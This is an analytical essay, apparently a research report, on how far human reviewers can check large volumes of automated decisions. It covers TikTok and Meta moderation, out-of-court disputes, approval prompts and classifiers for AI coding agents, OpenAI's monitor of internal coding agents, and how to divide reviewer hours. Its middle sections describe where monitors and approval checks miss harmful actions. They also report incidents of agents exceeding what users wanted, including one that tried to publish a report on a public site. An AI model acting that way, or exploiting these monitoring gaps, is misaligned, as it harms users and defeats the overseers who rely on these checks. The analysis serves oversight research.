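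Based on Social Media Today's figures, TikTok had an estimated 3,674 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025. If each spent 800 hours on cases, that would total about 2.9 million hours. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automated, which leaves about 7 million decided by people. With the 15.4 million complaints added, moderators would have had about 22 million items to review, at an average of about eight minutes each.

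The real figure is probably much lower, because moderators also review posts they leave up. If they left up nine posts for every one they removed, the average would drop to about two minutes. The average would be higher if software settled many of the complaints. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati warns that few reports specify whether moderators work full time, and that a moderator may be active for only a few hours a month. By comparison, members of the Board of Immigration Appeals had roughly 44 to 52 minutes per case in late 2025.

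The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, which is enough that one might look for an effect on accuracy. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.12% for late 2024 and 99.2% for early 2025. For late 2025, TikTok said that 97.6% of automated decisions had been confirmed correct, according to Social Media Today.

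The earlier figures describe TikTok's moderation systems in general and the last one covers only automated decisions, so they don't establish a decline. The material also changed, as TikTok included comments for the first time in late 2025, and reported removals rose from 27.8 million to 112 million. A proper test would compare the accuracy of the same moderators at different workloads, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners.

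### Outside bodies that can't see the post

Maynard counts 7,770 out-of-court decisions across all the very large platforms in the second half of 2025, with 85.5% going against the platform. A user can win because the platform did not send the evidence, so the high percentage does not necessarily mean that the platforms' internal review is poor.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Users won 88% of all decisions, but 59% of those in which the centre saw the content.

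| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The figures in this table may be biased because only the platform can supply a post it has taken down, whereas the centre can often follow a link to one that is still online. The centre saw the content in about a third of its decisions on removed posts. If platforms are more likely to send the content in cases they expect to win, the true share of bad removals among these disputes is higher than 52%. If the missing posts are mostly old ones that platforms couldn't find, there may be no such bias.

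Winning often changes nothing. Meta reported carrying out the outside body's decision in 32% of Facebook disputes in the first half of 2025. The centre took 65 days on average to decide, by which time few people may care about the post. (Meta's report gives a median of 42.5 hours for completing these disputes, but it starts the clock when the outside body's decision arrives.)

A small number of outside reviews can still matter if the platform changes its rules in response, because one changed rule could affect far more posts than outside reviewers could examine individually. Meta also refers some cases to the Oversight Board, a panel it set up. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, and had committed to carrying out 80% of them or exploring whether it could. The 80% includes recommendations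 that Meta agreed only to explore, so the share it carries out could be lower.

### Harmful posts that stay up

A user whose post disappears knows about it and has a reason to object. When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, someone has to see it, report it, learn that the platform rejected the report, and then complain. Members of a group that shares hateful posts among themselves are unlikely to report them.

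Facebook nevertheless received almost as many complaints about posts it had left up (1.94 million) as about posts it had removed (2.25 million). Only 10% of complaints about posts left up succeeded, compared with 35% of those about removed posts. The imbalance in complaints appears when we compare them with the number of errors of each kind.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million posts break the rules. With the precision and recall that Facebook reported, its software would remove 520 of them, along with about 22 harmless posts, and miss the other 480. It would wrongly leave up about 22 times as many posts as it wrongly removed. Its accuracy would still be 99.95%, because nearly all posts are harmless. This is how Facebook could report an accuracy of 100% with a recall of 52%.

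Applying the same rates to Facebook's 19.3 million automated removals in the first half of 2025 suggests that the software missed about 17 million rule-breaking posts. Human moderators removed at most 4.5 million of those, which leaves more than 12 million. Complaints led Meta to take down 190,252 posts, or about 1.5% of what the software and the moderators had missed. This estimate is very rough, because the recall figure comes from the following half-year and the platforms' odd results give good reason to doubt it. But complaints would have caught most of the missed posts only if recall were far higher than Facebook reported.

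Organised groups can make up for some of the missing complaints. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes about posts left up and only about 2,000 about posts removed, partly because civil society organisations submitted cases in bulk. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, challenged hate speech that had mostly slipped past automated filters or that the platforms had never assessed. Where the centre saw the content, it sided with digiQ 84% of the time. These groups look for posts that break the rules, so the 84% is not an estimate of how often platforms are wrong. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on cases from digiQ and two similar groups. The platforms ignored or rejected most of them, and the centre knows of only a handful that they carried out.

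### What random samples add

Measuring the posts that nobody reports requires a random sample. Meta uses samples to estimate *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. In late 2025 it estimated the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, down from 0.19% to 0.20% in the previous quarter. Prevalence weights each post by its views, so it is a better guide to harm than to the number of wrong decisions.

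Measured prevalence also depends on the people who label the sample. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training and procedures for its reviewers. If that is right, reviewers had missed perhaps a third of the violations in the earlier samples.

Meta publishes a much less useful number for wrongful removals. It says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in a quarter. Since 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, the statement would be true even if Meta had wrongly removed well over 100 million items. Dividing the errors by the number of removals would show how often a removal is wrong. Meta could presumably calculate that rate, since it told the EU that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by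 both its software and its reviewers.

Meta now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. This would allow larger samples, but if the AI misses the same violating posts as the removal software, the prevalence estimate will be too low. To detect that error, people would have to label part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels.

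## AI agents: people approving commands and checking alerts

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. They can pause for approval before acting, whereas on social media people usually get involved only after software has removed a post. Before an agent deletes a folder or installs a program, the developer sees the command and approves or rejects it. If every command reaches a person, coverage is 100%, as it is for patent examiners.

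In the other common arrangement, an automated monitor reads everything the agent does and sends human reviewers the few cases that look suspicious. Reviewers have far less to read, but they can only correct what the monitor sends them, so coverage depends on how many of the harmful actions it flags.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company began replacing those prompts with "auto mode" for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model) reads proposed commands and decides whether to block them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment the company ran before the change.

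A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command was planted, and nothing harmful ran even if the tester approved it.

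The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

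The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Fatigue is the obvious explanation if the vendor chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. Otherwise, some of the fall could reflect differences between testers, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

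### What the testers would add to the classifier

In this experiment, blocking a command whenever either the classifier or the tester stopped it would have caught only slightly more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two checks together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would still have had to answer every prompt.

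If the testers had done as well on those 116 commands as they did overall, they would have blocked about 16. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than 1% of the time, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. This assumes that the study used many different commands, because if it used only a handful, one or two of them could account for most of the 116 misses. People's true catch rate on such commands could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% would raise the combined catch rate only to about 90%.

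Letting people overrule the classifier could do much more damage. If developers had made the final decision on all 937 commands it blocked, and been no more attentive than the testers, they would have approved 800 of them, and the catch rate would have dropped to 13%.

Auto mode limits this risk by rarely involving the user. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission, and the software returns to manual approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. According to the earlier Anthropic post, the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent taking only harmless actions would accumulate 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions. People who see so few requests probably read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that, because its testers answered a steady stream of prompts.

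### How far the result carries

Developers working on their own projects might do better than the testers, who were using a disposable environment, because a developer who approves a dangerous command could lose a year's work.

The planted commands, however, were clearly dangerous. People would presumably catch even fewer dangerous ones that look routine, and the classifier might also catch fewer.

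The results also don't include how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so the 13.6% is hard to interpret on its own. In ordinary use, developers reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, they were only four or five times as likely to reject the dangerous command as a harmless one. Based on the 0.4% figure, the classifier was more than 200 times as likely to block a planted command as a harmless one. This comparison is rough because it combines different settings and because developers may reject a safe command just to have the agent do something else.

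Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in a product announcement, where it says that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed sets of changes to a codebase). But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the study's design to reverse.

The company's evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also excludes harmful sessions that the safety systems never flagged.

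### Harder tests for the classifier

The 89% is the classifier's result on one set of obvious dangers. The classifier's miss rate has varied from test to test, partly because Anthropic kept changing it.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in the testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | 5.7% |
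| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% |

The 52 real cases are the most relevant but also the fewest, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. They also exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise every deletion that might count as cleaning up.

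An outside test was much less favourable. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran several approval systems on a benchmark called SABER. With no approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Five systems that judge a command by its text, including auto mode, reduced this only to between 14.8% and 18.8%, so even the best of them prevented about a quarter of the harmful outcomes.

The paper promotes CAPER, a rival system that gives the approver a report of a command's observed effects. In a second set of tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

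It is more useful to compare the same approver with and without the report of effects. Each dangerous task had a "safe twin", in which the corresponding command did no harm. With the report, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of the twins. Without the report, it blocked the harmless command in 61.8% of the twins. In signal detection theory, an approver that sees only the text can change its criterion, but it needs better information to become more sensitive.

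People who answer permission prompts usually see only the command's text too. The experiment tested software approvers, so it's a guess whether a report of the command's effects would help a tired developer as much. But it would at least give the developer information that reading the text more carefully can't.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in its earlier post. The company takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. That is plausible, but an approval rate, like a reversal rate, can't show it alone. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who judged only safety would approve 99.9% of commands. The planted commands are much better evidence that people weren't reading.

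Many commands run without an approval prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions and people catch 13.6% of the ones they see, skipping the prompts in a quarter of sessions lowers the overall catch rate to 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%, and the rules would lower it further.

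*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105, through problems with both coverage and detection. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A few involved both problems. If the reports are mostly complaints, they leave out cases where a prompt worked.

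*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

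Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents or of worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. The survey relies on developers' own reports, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because the respondent had finished too quickly.

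### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of those plans, 13 times the rejection rate for single commands. The same people who approve nearly all single commands evidently do read some of what the agent shows them.

One reason may be time. A developer who spends six seconds on each of 100 prompts uses ten minutes, which would be enough to spend five minutes on each of two plans. A plan also describes in ordinary language what the agent is trying to achieve, which a developer can compare with what they wanted.

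But people reject plans because they prefer a different design or have thought of something to add, so the 39% is little evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous step. An experiment could test this by planting a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands. Until someone does that, the difference between 39% and 3% is evidence that people engage more with plans, but doesn't show whether they catch more harm in them.

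Approving a plan also doesn't cover what the agent decides to do later. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. Someone who had approved a plan to share the report on the company drive would have had no reason to expect that. Approving plans therefore works only if something else checks the individual actions.

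OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. Each step in a long session can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

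OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be minor. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so they can't provide a precise detection rate.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom. In more than half of the answers, they wanted agents whose actions have limits, are easy to observe or can be undone. The ability to undo actions would help scarce reviewers a great deal, because they could still correct a mistake that someone notices the next day.

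### Code that a model reviews first

In code review, a colleague normally reads a pull request before it becomes part of the main codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk about OpenAI's practice, describes adding a model to this routine. The model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories and comments on possible problems. Over 80% of developers' reactions have been positive.

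That figure measures whether developers welcome the comments, not how many bugs the model finds, because developers can't react to a bug it overlooks. OpenAI can make the model report only serious issues or every possible issue. Reporting every possible issue finds more bugs but also raises more false alarms.

Trębacz suggests that a comment is worth making if the expected saving is larger than the effort of checking it plus the expected harm if it is wrong. Suppose a bug would take 20 hours to fix later and checking a comment about it takes one hour. Ignoring any harm from false claims, the comment is worth making if it has more than a 5% chance of being right.

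Checking a difficult comment can realistically take an hour. Trębacz several times dismissed a comment as wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that the model was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also found it hard to judge code that wasn't their own. So the model saves people from searching for problems, but they can still need a lot of time to verify what it finds.

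Some developers have started to treat the model's approval as proof that code is safe to release. Suppose the model catches 60% of bugs and a careful colleague independently catches half of the rest. Together they catch 80%. If the colleague relaxes and catches only a tenth of the rest, the total falls to 64%. Trębacz said that over-reliance was not yet a prominent problem, judging by how often issues went unaddressed, but that measure excludes undetected issues.

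The model that reviews the code and the one that writes much of it are both part of Codex, OpenAI's coding system, so they may miss the same bugs. A human reader is most useful for catching those bugs, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that people won't necessarily be good at finding them.

### A thousand alerts from tens of millions of sessions

OpenAI also uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports the figures the company published that March. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end. It gave suspicious cases a category and a severity level, and alerted people to investigate.

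Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams. Many of these alerts came from the company's own tests, so there were fewer real problems than alerts.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, people read one session in 20,000, or about seven a day. At half an hour each, that is 500 hours of work over the five months, less than one full-time job. Reading all 20 million sessions at the same pace would take 10 million hours. In no other system described so far do people read such a small share of the cases. Social Security's appeals judges decide hundreds of thousands of cases a year themselves.

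When there are few alerts, people can examine each one properly, but the monitor may have missed many problems. In March, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real sessions.

Its best evidence was that the monitor had flagged every incident employees reported separately, along with others that people might not have noticed. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The same selection effect weakens Anthropic's test on 52 real actions.

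The monitor also could not read less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, mainly in unusual or local setups. That could still be nearly 20,000 of the 20 million sessions, or almost 20 times the number of alerts. The gap could matter if problems are more common in unusual setups.

### Measuring what a monitor misses

Random audits would be a good way to check insurance denials, but here they take a lot of reviewers' time because serious problems are so rare. Suppose OpenAI wanted to show that at most one in 20,000 of the sessions its monitor passed was harmful, which is the same as the alert rate. Auditors would have to read about 60,000 randomly chosen sessions and find none harmful. At ten minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about six years' work for one person.

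Planted cases take much less reviewer time. If the company inserted 300 records of harmful behaviour and the monitor flagged 270 of them, the detection rate would be 90%, with a plausible range of about 86% to 93%. People would need 45 hours to review the 270 alerts at ten minutes each. As with any planted errors, the result would apply only to problems similar to those planted.

GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with artificial attacks of this kind, but argues that the companies don't publish enough of the results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged case before anyone sees it. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of artificial attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

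The catch rate is the product of all these steps. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, the system catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. Publishing only the first number would make it look much better. The last factor is the human one, and Anthropic's experiment with testers shows why nobody should assume it is close to 100%. (Investigators who see seven alerts a day have a much better chance than developers who see hundreds of prompts.)

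OpenAI has since added more automated steps. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers that come before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the session, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. If the layers work as successive filters and each passes on 95% of the real problems it receives, people will see 81% of those problems. The company now also audits current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

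OpenAI has also expanded its coverage and now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. More coverage tends to produce more alerts, so either the automated layers must settle more of them or the company needs more reviewers. IT Brief UK named the teams that handled alerts in the March system but gave no headcount, so it is hard to tell how much spare capacity they had.

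Some reviewing has moved outside those teams. When the monitor for long sessions raises an alert, the user who started the task decides whether it is serious. Users know what they asked for, which a central reviewer may not, but they also want the task finished. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt them less often.

Customers who build products on OpenAI's models have to supply their own reviewers. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for these customers, explains that the company's monitor can stop some conversations when it finds a possible problem. The customer's staff must then compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. A flag doesn't prove that anything went wrong, and the monitor doesn't cover every type of request.

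The monitor also runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so an alert may arrive after the harm is done, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI still advises customers to have a person approve consequential actions first.

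## How to divide a fixed budget of reviewer hours

A company whose AI agents produce more work than its staff can read has to choose which cases to check and how long to spend on each. Researchers usually discuss this problem as *scalable oversight*. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the term as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs, so it mainly concerns work that is difficult to supervise.

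In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that the volume of AI actions is a more central problem than the difficulty of judging any one of them. People could judge most individual actions given enough time, but an AI takes too many for people to spend that long on each. The goal is then to get more accurate review from the same amount of human time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, agree that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

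Shlegeris also distinguishes between reviewing too few cases and reviewing them too late. Late reviews leave agents waiting for permission. At Meta, the share of code changes that got a review within 24 hours fell as changes became larger and more numerous, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). The company now lets software review low-risk changes, and the median review takes 35% less time than when people do it. (The software gets the easier changes, so the comparison flatters it.)

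### One day's budget

Suppose AI agents make 100,000 decisions a day and get 1,000 of them wrong. The reviewer-hour budget is 3,600 minutes, or about eight people working seven and a half hours each. The number of errors they correct depends on the total minutes (B), the minutes per case (t), the share of the chosen cases that are wrong (p) and the detection rate at that speed, d(t):

errors corrected = (B ÷ t) × p × d(t)

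Reviewers with a budget of B hours who spend t hours on each case can review B ÷ t cases. Spending more time on each case raises the detection rate but reduces the number of cases they can review.

| Plan | Cases reviewed | Wrong among them | Detection rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases, 6 minutes each | 600 | 6 | 70% | About 4 |
| Random cases, 1 minute each | 3,600 | 36 | 13.6% | About 5 |
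| Flagged cases, 6 minutes each | 600 | 180 | 70% | 126 |

The 70% figure is invented. The 13.6% figure is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, but pairing it with one minute is a guess. In the last row, an automated monitor picks the cases, and 30% of its flags are right.

Reviewers who check random cases catch four or five errors in 1,000 at either speed. When the monitor selects the cases, the same reviewers catch 30 times as many errors as they would by spending six minutes on each case in a random sample.

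Reviewing random cases could create more errors than it corrects. In the six-minute plan, 594 of the 600 decisions are right, so reviewers who wrongly overturn 1% of those would create about six errors while correcting four. If the same reviewers checked the flagged cases instead, they would create about four errors and correct 126.

Reviews can be late even when the budget covers all of a day's flags. If all 600 flags arrive in the same hour, the last one waits for most of a working day.

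### The monitor sets the ceiling

Even with the monitor, 874 of the 1,000 errors remain. The reviewers miss 54 of them, and the monitor never flags the other 820. Coverage is 18%, so perfect reviewers could catch at most 180 errors.

To vary the plan, we need to know how the detection rate changes with review time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from the mathematics of search. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ). Each extra minute therefore adds less to the chance of finding the error than the minute before. A detection rate of 70% at six minutes implies that κ is about five minutes.

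| Change to the flagged plan | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 126 |
| Twice the reviewer time, same 600 flags | 164 |
| Perfect reviewers | 180 |
| 60% of the flags are right instead of 30% | 252 |
| 1,200 flags, equally good, 3 minutes each | 163 |

Doubling the reviewers' hours adds 38 corrections, and doubling the monitor's accuracy adds 126. If the company can do either for the same money, it should improve the monitor.

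Spreading the same hours over 1,200 flags instead of 600 also helps. The detection rate drops from 70% to 45%, but reviewers see twice as many errors. At least 16% of the second 600 flags have to be right, or the reviewers would do better to stick with the first 600. The formula also assumes that reviewers can start finding errors from the first second. If they need two minutes to understand a case first, short reviews do much worse.

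A simulation of US food benefits has a similar ceiling. Under a 2025 law, states must start paying part of the cost of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) if errors reach 6% of the money they pay out. Many states could reduce errors by having experienced staff check some applications before payment. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared ways of choosing which applications to check.

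Reviewers can search cases that a statistical model rates as risky, or they can check specific discrepancies that an AI system flags. Searching one part of a case file takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in that part. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. In California, checking flags brought the error rate below 6% with about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based searching needed. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags while the rate was still above 6%. An AI system that reads only the case file can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

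Reviewers did best when they checked the flags first and then searched risky cases that had no flags. This combination brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below 6%, compared with 25 for risk-based searching alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combination and risk-based searching reached the target, searching alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer effort.

Part of that advantage comes from assuming that checking a flag is faster and more reliable than searching. The study simulated its flags, and nobody has yet shown that AI can find these errors well enough. The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. The ceiling was less stable, with flags alone being enough in anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect.

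### How many unflagged cases to audit

Random audits let the company estimate how many errors are in the other 99,400 decisions, which it can't do from the flagged cases. In the simplest case, auditors find no errors in k random cases and can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is roughly 3/k.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Time at 6 minutes each | Days of the whole budget |
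|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 hours | 0.05 |
| 1% | About 300 | 30 hours | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 300 hours | 5 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 30,000 hours | 500 |

Three hundred audits spread over a month take only one of the 60 reviewer hours available each day. But a 1% limit on the error rate still allows 994 wrong decisions a day among the unflagged cases, more than the 820 in the example. A sample of 300 from those cases would contain no errors only about one time in 12. Usually the auditors would find two or three errors and could use them to make a rough estimate of the error rate.

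The auditors also have to be good at finding errors. If they catch only 70% of them, 300 clean audits rule out error rates above 1.4% rather than above 1%.

In the bottom row of the table, one decision in 100,000 is a disaster, so the agents cause one a day. Ruling out that rate would take the entire budget for 500 days, and the company would learn of the disasters some other way long before then. Planted cases test for errors this rare with fewer reviewer hours.

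These sample sizes assume that errors are independent. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI system wrote 140 financial briefs without a mistake, which would put its error rate below 2.1%. But the briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings, so Lijo calls the calculation generous. If briefs from the same filings always succeed or fail together, there are only 20 independent observations, and the limit rises to 14%.

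Random audits need far fewer cases to find a failure when failures are common. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from AI. The audits test whether anyone still understands work that AI mostly did. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Auditors could choose most projects by warning signs, but Bodkin and colleagues want some chosen at random so that the results can show a trend. There is no evidence yet of how well such audits would work.

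### Correcting errors or removing their cause

Correcting a flagged decision fixes only that case. Suppose a badly worded instruction makes the agents get 50 decisions wrong every day, and reviewers need 40 hours to find and fix the instruction.

The team could move a quarter of its hours from reviewing flags to other work, spending five hours a day auditing 50 random cases and ten hours investigating the causes of errors. Reviewers would then have 4.5 minutes per flag instead of six, and would correct 107 errors a day instead of 126. The loss is small because reviewers find the fewest errors in the last minutes they spend on each case.

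After four days the team has given up about 76 corrections and fixed the instruction. From then on the agents make 50 fewer errors a day. Reviewers would have caught a few of those anyway, but the team still makes up its loss within two days. If the instruction had caused only five errors a day, making up the loss would take more than two weeks. The fix might still be worthwhile for a stable system, but not if the company is about to replace the model.

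Investigators need records of how errors happened. In SNAP, state auditors re-interview a random sample of households and record where and why each error arose. For example, a caseworker may have entered the wrong wages or ignored housing costs that the household reported. Chohlas-Wood used these records to judge which errors AI could detect. But a random sample helps only if reviewers find the errors and someone acts on them, as the failed quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals illustrates.

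The budget may also be too small. Whether it is depends on the consequences of a missed error, as with patent examiners' hours and later litigation. Lijo's example assumes that an error takes ten minutes to repair if a reviewer catches it and ten hours if nobody does. Under those assumptions, a seventh minute on each flagged case would save almost ten minutes of later work. Reviewers should spend about 18 minutes on each flag, which would take three times the present budget.

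By the same calculation, the errors corrected by checking justify the reviewers' time only when at least 0.85% of cases are wrong. The error rate among the unflagged cases is 0.82%, so corrections alone don't justify auditing them. The audits are still worth the time because the company learns about the system from them.

Lijo's model also implies that a reviewer who keeps checking for as long as it is worthwhile will leave the same share of errors in the final work whether the AI is wrong 30% of the time or 3%. A better AI saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't make the final work more accurate until it is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile.

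### AI help for reviewers

AI can help reviewers correct more errors per hour by choosing which cases they see and by helping them judge those cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested both uses on the task of deciding whether 1,918 sentences from AI-generated answers were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right on 75.1% individually and on 80.6% by majority vote among several raters.

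The AI had low confidence on 280 of the sentences. It classified only 60.5% of those correctly, while the human majority classified 71.3% correctly. Using the human answers for the 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences, using separate groups of raters. The only one that clearly worked was showing raters the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. Those raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had misjudged, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

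In a larger follow-up, majority answers from people who saw only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. That is about 69 more correct answers than the AI gave alone, while unassisted people added about 30. Raters managed 14 or 15 difficult sentences an hour, so either arrangement would take a little over 100 hours with five or six ratings per sentence. Showing people the evidence would reduce the reviewer time per extra correct answer from about three and a half hours to one and a half.

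That probably overstates how much the evidence helped. The unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, and many raters had practised since. In a still later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. By then the evidence made no measurable difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

Another trial comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, which gets as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the creditor wins because the debtor doesn't respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that court attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court granted every one, including six that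 it should have refused because of serious defects.

Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and cites the passages it relied on, then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They sometimes followed it when it was wrong, but caught most of its mistakes.

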